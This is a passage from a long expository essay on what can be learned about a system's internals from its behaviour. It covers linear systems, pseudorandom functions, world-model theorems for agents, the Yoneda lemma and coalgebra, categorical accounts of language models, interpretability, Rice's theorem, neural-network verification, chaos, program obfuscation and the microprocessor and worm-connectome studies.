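Here x is the internal state, u is the input, y is the output, and A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers (matrices). If the system starts at x = 0 and receives an input of 1 followed by zeros, the outputs are C·B, then C·A·B, then C·A²·B and so on. The response to any other input is a sum of delayed and rescaled copies of this one. The quantities C·Aᵏ·B, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, therefore determine the system's entire input-output behaviour from rest, and an outside observer can learn nothing else about A, B and C.

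Input-output behaviour leaves quite a lot open about a system's internals. Take a leaking tank that loses half its water every minute, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 1. One litre poured in gives readings of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. With B = 2 and C = 0.5 the readings are identical, although the internal number is twice as large, as if the water were measured in half-litres. When a system has several internal numbers, descriptions that give the same readings can differ by more than units. One model of a house might use the temperatures of two rooms, while another uses their sum and difference. Any reversible change of coordinates leaves C·Aᵏ·B, and therefore the readings, unchanged.

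In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that whole parts of a system can also be missing from its behaviour. Some parts can't be driven, because no input affects them, and others can't be observed, because they don't affect the output. Only the part that is both drivable and observable contributes to C·Aᵏ·B. The smallest realisation contains only that part, and any two smallest realisations differ only by a change of coordinates, which is the linear counterpart of the three-state machine's uniqueness.

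The hidden parts can still matter to the system's owner. Suppose the tank's controller has an extra internal number that grows by 10% at each step and has no effect on the reading. After a single input of 1 and another 100 steps, the number will be close to 14,000. The output shows no sign of this growth until something inside breaks and the linear model stops applying.

If a system has at most n internal numbers, its first 2n outputs after a single input determine all the rest. Suppose the first four outputs are 1, 1, 2, 3. With at most two internal numbers, the next two outputs must be 5 and 8, because the only rule that fits is to add the previous two. With three internal numbers, the fifth output could be anything.

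### When a short rule looks random

The combination lock hides its code by giving almost no information. Cryptographers have also designed boxes that return an informative output for every input and still, as far as anyone knows, can't be predicted. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced them in the mid-1980s as *pseudorandom functions*.

A pseudorandom function is a family of rules, one for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the output for any input quickly. An observer without the key may submit any inputs and study the answers. The requirement is that no efficient observer can tell the box apart from one that picks a random output for each new input, except with a negligible advantage. In symbols, if D is the observer's procedure and ends by guessing "keyed box" or "random box",

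|P(D guesses "keyed" with the keyed box) − P(D guesses "keyed" with the random box)|

must shrink faster than one over any power of the key's length.

An observer who can't tell a pseudorandom function from a random one can't predict its outputs either. Suppose each output is one bit, and someone could predict the pseudorandom function's outputs on new inputs 60% of the time. Nobody can do better than 50% with a random function, so this person could tell the two apart by counting correct predictions. Seeing a million outputs of a pseudorandom function is therefore almost no help in predicting its output on a new input.

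With a 128-bit key, a few hundred output bits are usually enough to rule out every key except the right one. But finding the right key by trial means testing up to 2¹²⁸ keys, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys a second. The obstacle is computation, whereas in Moore's problem it is a shortage of observations. L* does not help, because its running time grows with the number of states, and the program, though short, would need an astronomical number of states as an automaton that reads its input bit by bit.

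Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe there are, because decades of attacks on the best candidates have failed. If they are right, no general method can predict every compact system from its behaviour in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result. Pseudorandom functions are designed to resist prediction, and a rat or a neural network trained on ordinary data may be much easier to predict.

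### Agents that must contain a world model

For systems that pursue goals, some theorems derive internal structure from behaviour. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published an early one under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved less than the title claims, only that at least one of the best regulators responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which could mean doing the same thing in every state.

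In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a single decision after being told how somebody has altered its environment. They proved that if the agent decides as well as possible after every alteration in a large set, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its payoff. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, with the probabilities needed to work out the results of interventions.

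The procedure looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that seeding the clouds brings rain with an unknown probability q. Compared with leaving an umbrella at home, taking it gains 3 points in rain and loses 1 point in dry weather. The experimenter tells the agent that with probability p somebody will seed the clouds, and that otherwise somebody will ensure dry weather. The chance of rain is then pq, and the expected gain from the umbrella is

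3pq − (1 − pq) = 4pq − 1.

The gain is zero when pq = 1/4. If the agent starts taking the umbrella once p rises above 0.5, then q must be 0.5. The experimenter has learned the effect of cloud seeding without seeding any clouds or asking the agent about the weather. With other mixtures of interventions, the same method recovers the remaining probabilities and the causal links.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't see, and the experimenter has to know the payoffs. The decision must not affect the environment that determines the payoff, so the theorem covers a forecaster but not a robot that moves things about. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, but not for finely balanced ones. For example, if a variable changes how widely a payoff varies but not its average, it never alters the best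 decision, so the agent's behaviour can't reveal it. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent is given goals made up of several steps. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

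The experimenter extracts the model by setting either-or goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 30% of pushes, and its goal is to push the door 100 times after pressing one of two buttons. If it presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it presses the blue button, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't influence the door, so it can only choose the more likely result. A perfect robot chooses blue for every r up to 29 and red from 30 onwards, because the median number of openings is 30. The experimenter watches only the first button press for each value of r, and concludes from the switch at 30 that the probability is about 0.3.

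For an imperfect agent, the switch can come somewhat early or late. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the bound is about 0.07. With 10,001 steps it is about 0.007. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound with 101 steps is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability, so a competent agent might contain no information about how likely the event is.

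Agents that optimise only for the next step are an exception. To get through a door on its next move, an agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate whether the chance is 30% or 90%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind place no limits on the probabilities.

The method was also tested on agents trained in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and the error fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work on imperfect agents, though 20 states is a very small test.

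*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state of the environment. It also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. For the 30% door, the agent might choose between three openings in a row, which has a 2.7% chance, and ten failures in a row, which has a 2.8% chance. Its choices between different run lengths narrow down the door's probability of opening.

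The result is odd for agents that can't fully observe their environment, as Cifuentes acknowledges. An agent that can't tell any two states apart could still meet the theorem's standard. It only has to calculate its first action. After that it could wander at random, because nothing penalises delay and it will reach the right place eventually. The goals also refer to the real states of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

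### What the theorems leave open

The 2025 procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities, which may differ from the agent's beliefs. To interpret the result as the agent's beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, which presupposes that it has one. The procedure can also miss knowledge, because an agent that understands its surroundings but plans badly may fail too many goals for its choices to reveal what it knows.

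The recovered probabilities also don't always show what causes what. If two features of the environment change at the same moment, the same probabilities usually fit either direction of causation. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing the direction, but it needs to know the direction if someone may intervene on one of the features. The agent in the 2024 theorem faces such interventions, which is why more can be recovered from its behaviour.

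Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world. The theorem seems to establish less. It shows that an observer could compute a world model from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent plans with one. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would pass the same test, just as the table of products matched repeated addition. Brooks could accept that the information is somewhere in the agent and still deny that any part of it works as a map. A behaviourist could say the same of one of Tolman's rats, even if it found nearly the best route to any sequence of places in the maze.

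Such a table isn't feasible, however. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so an agent that handles them all must produce its choices in some more compact way, perhaps by combining a stored model with a planning procedure. A limit on size therefore rules out many possible internals, as it did for Moore's machines, but several compact ones may remain. Even researchers who can see every weight in a neural network sometimes find rival circuits that explain its behaviour equally well.

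## Objects defined by their relations and objects defined by their parts

Different machines can have the same input-output behaviour, so behaviour alone often doesn't determine the internals. Category theory, which Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded in 1945, seems to offer a way round this problem. It describes objects purely by the maps between them, and its Yoneda lemma implies that two objects with matching maps are the same for every mathematical purpose. If this carried over to physical systems, someone who knew all of a system's relations to other things would learn little more by examining its internals.

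### Categories and maps

A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, called *morphisms* or maps. If f is a map from A to B and g is a map from B to C, they compose into a map g∘f from A to C, which means "f first, then g". When three maps follow one another, composing either adjacent pair first gives the same result. Every object has an identity map to itself, which changes nothing when composed with another map. The definition doesn't refer to what an object contains.

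In the category of sets, the objects are sets and the maps are functions. Another category has groups as its objects, where a *group* is a collection of reversible operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a square by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Maps between groups, called *homomorphisms*, must preserve combination, which means that combining two operations and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map to each operation and then combining the results.

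Isomorphism can be defined using only the composition of maps. Two objects A and B are isomorphic if there are maps f from A to B and g from B to A such that g∘f is the identity on A and f∘g is the identity on B.

### Two definitions of the number 2

Standard set theory defines a set by its members, so two sets are equal exactly when they have the same members. Mathematicians build everything else, including numbers, from the empty set ∅, but they can build the numbers in more than one way. Benacerraf (1965) imagined two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Both take 0 to be the empty set. Ernie's successor of x is the set containing x and all the members of x, while Johnny's is the set containing only x (quoted in Rössler, 2014, *Retour sur Benacerraf*).

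| Number | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |

The children agree on every sum and product. But Ernie's 2 has two members, including 0, while Johnny's 2 has one member, which isn't 0. No fact of arithmetic shows who is right. Benacerraf concluded that numbers can't be sets, because identifying 2 with any particular set gives it features that have nothing to do with how people use the number.

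Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, dispute this and argue that mathematical practice gives good reasons to prefer Ernie's definition, which comes from John von Neumann. The definition is convenient because each number n has exactly n members, which are the numbers smaller than n. Someone who agrees with Benacerraf can accept that Ernie's definition is more useful and still deny that it reveals what 2 is.

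In 1964 William Lawvere published axioms for sets that avoid the children's dispute. According to *Axiomatic Method and Category Theory* (2012), they differ from the standard axioms mainly in starting from the composition of functions instead of membership. Let 1 be a set with one member. A function from 1 to a set X picks out a single member of X, and there is one such function for every member. So a member of X can be defined as a function from 1 to X. Tom Leinster points out in *Rethinking set theory* (2012) that applying a function f to a member x is then the composite f∘x. This isn't circular, because 1 can be defined without mentioning members, as a set to which every set has exactly one function.

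Lawvere described the natural numbers as a set N with a starting member 0 and a successor function s. Given any other set with a starting member and a function to repeat, exactly one function from N matches start to start and step to step, and this condition singles out the natural numbers. Ernie's numbers and Johnny's both meet it, and exactly one isomorphism between them preserves 0 and the successor. The number 2 is the composite s∘s∘0, a map from 1 to N. One cannot ask whether 0 is a member of 2, because 2 is a map here and only sets have members.

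### Distinguishing two groups from outside

Maps can also reveal differences between objects of the same size. The four rotations of a square form the cyclic group of order 4. The four ways to operate a pair of light switches (flip neither, the left one, the right one, or both) form the Klein four-group. As bare sets, the two groups are isomorphic because each has four members.

The group of order 2 contains "do nothing" and one operation t that undoes itself when repeated. A homomorphism from this group has to send t to an operation that also undoes itself. Among the rotations, only 0° and 180° do so, which gives 2 homomorphisms. All four switch operations undo themselves, which gives 4. The rotation and switch groups can't be isomorphic, because an isomorphism would pair each homomorphism into one with a homomorphism into the other, and the counts would be equal.

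Other probes are less informative. The group with one member has a single homomorphism into each of these groups, and so does the group of order 3. The integers under addition have four homomorphisms into each, because the number 1 can go to any of the four operations and that choice determines where every other number goes.

Composition still distinguishes the two groups. Doubling is a homomorphism from the whole numbers to themselves, and composing it with a probe replaces the chosen operation with the same operation done twice. For the square, this leaves two distinct probes, which choose the rotations by 0° and 180°. For the switches, it leaves only the probe that chooses "do nothing". An observer who only counted the original probes would miss this difference.

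### The Yoneda lemma

The lemma, named after the Japanese mathematician Nobuo Yoneda, applies to all categories. For any objects A and X, there is a set of all maps from X to A. A map g from Y to X turns each map p from X to A into the map p∘g from Y to A. The sets for every X, together with the rules for composing their maps, make up the full record of the maps into A.

The record is one example of a more general arrangement F. This assigns a set F(X) to each object X, and a function F(g) from F(X) to F(Y) to each map g from Y to X, in a way that respects identities and composition. A *natural transformation* from A's record to F is a consistent translation between them. It sends every map p from X to A to an element t(p) of F(X), and it has to satisfy

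t(p∘g) = F(g)(t(p)).

The Yoneda lemma states that these translations correspond one to one with the elements of F(A).

To prove this, suppose a translation t sends the identity map on A to an element u of F(A). Any map p from X to A is the identity composed with p, so the rule gives t(p) = F(p)(u). Therefore u determines t. Conversely, for any u in F(A), define t(p) as F(p)(u). Then t(p∘g) = F(p∘g)(u) = F(g)(F(p)(u)) = F(g)(t(p)), so t is a translation, and it sends the identity to u.

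Now suppose that A and B have matching records, meaning that for every X, the maps from X to A pair off with the maps from X to B, and the pairing respects composition. By the lemma, with B's record as F, there is a single map f from A to B such that the pairing always sends p to f∘p. Some map g from B to A pairs with the identity on B, so f∘g is that identity. Then f∘(g∘f) = (f∘g)∘f = f, so g∘f and the identity on A both pair with f. Since the pairing is one to one, g∘f is the identity on A, and A and B are isomorphic.

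### Why a sealed box is a harder case

Math3ma's *The Yoneda Perspective* compares the idea that an object is defined by its relations to viewing a sculpture that resembles an elephant from one side and two giraffes from another. Each new viewpoint adds information, and "all vantage points give all information". An engineer with a sealed box never has all of them. The proof of the Yoneda lemma even uses the object itself as a probe, since it starts from the object's identity map. Sometimes a few probes are enough. For example, the maps from a one-point set to any other set pick out all of that set's members. But the engineer must know what kind of object is in the box to know which few probes are enough.

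Maps in a category respect the structure of the objects. To decide whether a function into the group of rotations is a homomorphism, someone has to know how rotations combine. An engineer with a sealed box is still trying to find out that kind of structure. Mathematicians usually start with a known object and compile the record of its maps. The lemma guarantees that this record loses no information about the object, but it provides no way to obtain the record from tests.

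The choice of maps also determines which differences count. The lookup program and the repeated-addition program give the same products. In a category with a map from one program to another whenever their answers agree, the two are isomorphic. If a map must also match each step of one program with a step of the other, they are not isomorphic, because the lookup takes one step and the addition takes many. An input-output test is a probe that detects only answers. The lemma holds in both categories, so it can't show which of them describes what the programs "really" are. Even in the stricter category, a program running on silicon and the same program running on relays would be one object.

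Some researchers on consciousness have nevertheless hoped to apply the lemma to *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences such as seeing red. They propose to characterise each quale by its relations to all the others, with degrees of dissimilarity between colours as the maps. Topos Institute's *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces* (2025) discusses this proposal. The lemma yields rather little here. If colours A and B have the same dissimilarity to every colour, then B is as far from A as A is from itself, which is zero. This shows that the dissimilarity ratings can't separate A from B, but not that they capture what either colour is like to see.

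Not every relation gives a category. Red resembles orange and orange resembles yellow, but red may not resemble yellow, so resemblance doesn't compose and the Yoneda lemma doesn't apply to it. Capucci (2023), in *No, the Yoneda lemma doesn’t solve the problem of qualia*, warns that category theory's generality and apparent simplicity make it "very prone to cargo-culting", meaning people copy its forms without the conditions that make them work.

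Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world behind our perceptions only by its structure, the pattern of relations among things we can't observe. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that if we claim only that *some* relation with a given structure holds among those things, the claim has almost no content.

Suppose someone claims that some relation arranges a spoon, a key, a coin and a cork in a cycle. This is true of any four things, because anyone can list them in an order and define "next" by the list. The claim therefore implies only that there are at least four things. Specifying the relation, for example as "weighs more than", would make the claim informative, but it would no longer be purely structural. Russell accepted this objection in a letter to Newman.

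The Yoneda lemma isn't open to this objection within mathematics, because a category's definition specifies its maps. When someone applies the lemma to a physical system, they have to decide which physical relations are the maps, which raises Newman's question again. The same question arises for neural networks. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that researchers can map any high-level explanation onto any division of a network into parts, unless they make an assumption about how the network represents information, such as linearity. Without such an assumption, finding *some* mapping between an algorithm and a network is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

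### Coalgebra and the final object

Coalgebra matches the black-box problem more closely. A coalgebra describes a system by what one step reveals and where it leads. If S is the set of states, I the set of inputs and O the set of outputs, the system is a function

S → O × Sᴵ,

which gives each state an output and, for every possible input, a next state. In the divisible-by-three box, for example, the state "remainder 1" goes to the output 0, together with the next states "remainder 1" after a 0 and "remainder 2" after a 1.

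A map between two systems sends each state of one to a state of the other with the same output. Taking a step and then applying the map must also lead to the same state as applying the map and then taking the step. For example, a map from the six-state machine that counts 1s modulo six to the three-state machine sends 4 to remainder 1 and 5 to remainder 2. There is no map in the other direction, because three 1s return the smaller machine to its original state but not the larger one.

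All possible behaviours together form a system, with each behaviour as a state. A behaviour assigns an output to every finite input history. Its present output is the one for the empty history, and an input moves it to the behaviour that gives the outputs from then on. Every system has exactly one map into this system, which sends each state to its behaviour, because a map must preserve the output after every series of inputs. This makes the system of behaviours a *final object*, meaning an object with exactly one map from every object in its category. The one-point set, for example, is a final object among sets.

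The states of both six-state machines, the one that counts modulo six and the one that stores the latest input, map to the same three points. These points form the minimal machine built from histories. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their starting states map to the same point of the final object.

The Yoneda lemma uses the maps from every object into a given one. These maps can distinguish the two machines, because the three-state machine has a map into itself but none into the machine that counts modulo six. A black-box experimenter, by contrast, learns at most the single map from a machine to the final object, which merges any states that lead to the same outputs.

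The final object also depends on what an observer can see in one step. For example, Milner's two vending machines map to different points if the outputs include which buttons work. In this respect, choosing O and I is the same as choosing Ashby's list of variables. Coalgebra then shows which differences a complete set of tests would reveal, but an engineer testing a lock with a six-digit code still has to find the code.

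### Language as a category

Researchers have used these ideas to describe language models, mostly without examining their internals. Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, treat texts as objects. Each pair of texts has a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the second text extends the first. A category with such values instead of sets of maps is called *enriched*. In their example, "red" extends to "red firetruck" with probability 0.02 and to "red idea" with probability 0.00001. These probabilities compose by multiplication, so if "red firetruck" extends to some longer text with probability 0.1, then "red" extends to that text with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

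Bradley and her colleagues propose that the meaning of a text x is the function h that gives the probability of each possible extension of x. They prove a version of the Yoneda lemma for such functions. Let f be any function from texts to numbers between 0 and 1 such that f(c) is always at least f(x) times the probability that c extends x. They compare h with f by taking the smallest value of f(c)/h(c) over all texts c, capped at 1, and the lemma is that this value equals f(x). The ratio is f(x) at c = x, because a text extends itself with probability 1, and it is never lower because of the condition on f.

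The functions therefore preserve all the probabilities between texts, and they can also combine in ways the texts can't. In a simpler version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains both "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". This implication doesn't hold in the context of "ruby".

Identifying these functions with meanings is a proposal in the tradition of explaining meaning by use, and the theorem does not prove it. Taken literally, the proposal gives "sofa" and "couch" different meanings, because a text can contain one without the other. An account of synonyms would have to compare the words around them. The construction uses only a language model's output probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities would have the same category even if their internals differed.

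In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) asks what a model could do if it had learned its training task perfectly. He builds a category from the model's internal representations. Two inputs with the same representation count as one object, because nothing that uses only the representation can distinguish them. A task then assigns answers to inputs consistently with the category's maps.

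Yuan proves that such an ideal model can solve a task by prompting alone exactly when the task is *representable*, meaning that a single object, used as the prompt, has relations to all the others that match the task's answers. For example, training a model only to recognise which of four rotations was applied to an image does not guarantee that prompting will make it classify what the image shows. The network may still have learned more than the task required.

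Yuan also proves that further training can solve any task defined on the category, given enough resources. A third theorem covers pairs of categories, such as image descriptions and images. If the descriptions fit into the category of images with all their relations intact, and a model aligns the two perfectly, then a description such as "avocado chair" corresponds to an image even if the training data contained no such image.

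These results follow quite directly from Yuan's definitions and the Yoneda lemma, and most of the substance is in the definitions. They do little to help a user predict what a real model will do, because the user would first have to know which tasks are representable in it, and the easiest way to find that out is usually to try some prompts.

### Explanations that have to match the parts

Two papers from 2026 apply category theory to interpretability. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose four conditions for a model to be interpretable to a particular person. One is that the person can predict the model's outputs. If they translate an input into familiar terms and reason about it, they must reach the same answer as if they ran the model and translated its output. Barbiero and colleagues consider this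 condition necessary but not sufficient, because someone can predict a model's outputs without understanding its internal behaviour. Checking every input is also infeasible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels.

Barbiero and colleagues' other conditions are that the model keeps only the information relevant to the task, that its concepts mean what the person means by them, and that it is of a type the person can reason about, such as a linear model. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that the four conditions together are sufficient.

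Gauderis and colleagues separate a model's wiring diagram from the functions its components compute. An explanation gives each component a human-readable description, which has to agree with a description based on what the component does. They distinguish an explanation that only produces the model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Repeated addition would be the first kind of explanation for the lookup program.

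They then look for shorter explanations by redividing the model into simpler parts while keeping its overall function. They prove that the shortest explanation is no longer than the description of the parts and their wiring plus the interpretation that relates those parts to human concepts. By this measure, a more compact division is an improvement exactly when it shortens the description by at least as much as it lengthens the interpretation.

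That second result nearly restates their definition of the total cost. The link to human understanding depends on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, and the paper reports no experiment that tests it. The method could also replace one mechanism with another. If the original diagram shows the lookup program as a single component, repeated addition is a permitted redivision, because it computes the same function and may take less space to describe. A finer original diagram rules out more of these substitutions, but drawing one requires knowing the internals. Gauderis and colleagues also note that dividing a model into simpler parts makes the diagram larger, and that if the diagram becomes exponentially large, nobody can work out the model's behaviour by combining the parts.

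## Deriving behaviour from known internals

Someone who knows all of a system's parts and connections can usually run it, or a simulation of it, and see what it does. Each run gives the output for one input. A shortcut is an argument or calculation that establishes a fact about many inputs without running the system on all of them.

Suppose a program takes a whole number from 0 to 999,999,999, adds up its digits and outputs 1 if the total is divisible by 9. Finding the exact share of inputs that give a 1 by running the program on all of them takes a billion runs. *Sampling*, which means estimating a system's average behaviour by running it on randomly drawn inputs, needs far fewer. A thousand runs would put the share at about 11%, give or take one percentage point. But a number is divisible by 9 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 9, so anyone who reads the code and knows this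 rule can work out that exactly 111,111,112 inputs give a 1. The rule is a fact about numbers and is not in the code. For many systems nobody knows a fact like this, and for some questions there is no general way to find one.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that reads another program's text and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. The new program would then run forever if the checker's output was yes and stop if it was no. The checker would therefore be wrong about the new program when it was given its own text.

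Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about input-output behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For each such property, no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for stopping. For example, a checker for the property "doubles every number it is given" could be used to find out whether a program M stops on input w. The checker is applied to a new program T, which takes any number x, runs M on w and then outputs 2x. T doubles every number if M stops on w, and outputs nothing if M runs for ever. Checking T for doubling would therefore determine whether M stops on w, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. The same construction works for any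 property that a program with no output lacks, with some program that has the property in place of doubling. If a program with no output has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property.

The theorem concerns methods that must work for every program in a general-purpose language, where programs have unlimited time and memory. A programmer can still prove that one particular program doubles numbers. The theorem also doesn't apply to a machine with a fixed number of states, such as the divisible-by-three box, or to a single pass through a neural network, which takes a fixed number of steps. Someone could in principle test such a network on every input that a computer can represent, but this would take too much computation.

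### Checking a finite network

Even a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has too many possible inputs to test one by one, and there is probably no fast general alternative. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known method for finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

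The problem is hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. A network can compute hundreds of these clauses, using 1 − a for "not a", and add up the results. Finding out whether the total can ever equal the number of clauses means finding out whether some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

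Many real networks are easier to check than this. Fixing which units have positive inputs reduces the whole network to a linear formula. Katz and colleagues used this to prove properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but their method ruled out most of them in large groups.

Estimating an average is much easier than ruling out every exception. Running a network on ten thousand random inputs gives the share of inputs that produce a particular output to within about one percentage point, however large the network is. The same runs would probably miss an exception that occurs for only one input in a million.

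### Chaos

Sometimes a shortcut exists but doesn't help much with prediction. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). There is a formula for its value after n steps:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀).

Nobody has to work through the steps in between. But the factor 2ⁿ means that an error in the starting value roughly doubles with each step. In a chaotic system, a small error grows on average in proportion to exp(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest acceptable size, so the horizon is

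(1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

In this example λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln(10⁹)/0.693, or about 30 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps.

We can predict the positions of the planets much further ahead. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would reach 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. The laws of motion are well established, but small errors in the starting positions still limit the prediction, and a faster computer would not remove them.

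As with the roulette wheel, averages can be much easier to predict than single paths. For almost any starting value, x is below 0.25 a third of the time, and a mathematician can derive this from the formula without computing any steps.

### Program obfuscation

Someone who can read a program's code seems to have an obvious advantage over someone who can only run it. Cryptographers have made this claim exact by asking whether programmers can scramble code so thoroughly that reading it gives no advantage. An *obfuscator* turns a program into another that has the same input-output behaviour and is not much longer or slower. The strongest requirement, called *virtual black-box* obfuscation, is that an observer who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can efficiently work out anything that an observer could efficiently work out from the scrambled code.

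In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can meet this requirement for every program. Their proof uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, α and β. Program C outputs β when given α, and 0 for any other input. Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on α for a limited time and outputs 1 if the result is β. Observers who can only submit inputs have almost no chance of guessing α, so they can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0. But an observer with the scrambled code of both programs can give C's code to D, which outputs 1. Scrambling can't prevent this, because any version of C with the same behaviour still outputs β when given α. Barak and his co-authors then combined the two programs into one.

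The proof uses specially built programs, so it doesn't show that source code is always informative. The keypad lock is a counterexample if it is a program with a long enough passcode. The programmer can store the output of a one-way function applied to the passcode, as websites do with passwords, and have the program apply the same function to each attempt and compare the results. As far as anyone knows, reading this program is hardly better than trying passcodes at random, whereas opening the cover of a mechanical lock does help.

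Barak and his co-authors proposed a weaker requirement, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which their proof doesn't rule out. It requires that when two programs have the same length and the same behaviour, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, if the lookup table for products and the repeated-addition program were padded to the same length and one of them was obfuscated this way, nobody could tell in a reasonable time which mechanism the programmer had started with. The obfuscated version may still reveal facts beyond the program's behaviour, if every program of that length with that behaviour reveals them.

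Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for such an obfuscator in 2013. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai described one that is secure if several well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. It is far too slow for ordinary use, but if those assumptions hold, no general method can recover the original mechanism from finished code. Training a neural network isn't meant to hide anything, so its weights may be much easier to analyse, though this isn't guaranteed.

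### A microprocessor that neuroscientists could not explain

A system's internals can be hard to understand even when they aren't hidden. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its connections. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

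They first removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to parts of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred transistors were essential to only one or two of the games. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed does some small step, perhaps in an addition, that the other two games did not require. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because no part of the chip is designed for that game.

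Jonas and Kording looked for transistors in the simulated chip whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Several matched closely, although none had a direct role in setting brightness. A statistical method that summarises the activity of many transistors with a few patterns identified the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. But none of these results led to the account an engineer would give, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes numbers to an adder. They could predict the effect of removing any transistor, but only by running the simulation each time.

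Comparing the chip to a brain is open to reasonable objections. A brain usually keeps working after losing one neuron, whereas a chip may stop if one transistor fails. Whole games are also poor behaviours to test, because each uses nearly all of the chip. Experimenters who ran single instructions, such as "add these two numbers", might well have found the adder. Engineers understand the 6502, and hobbyists have used their knowledge of logic design to trace how particular circuits work from the same reconstructed layout. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on these methods when the experimenter has no idea what the parts might be for, but it is weak evidence that a wiring diagram is useless.

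### The worm's wiring diagram

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections among neurons, or *connectome*, of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They had traced the connections through electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm. Other teams have since corrected the map and mapped more worms, but researchers still can't derive most of the worm's behaviour from its connectome.

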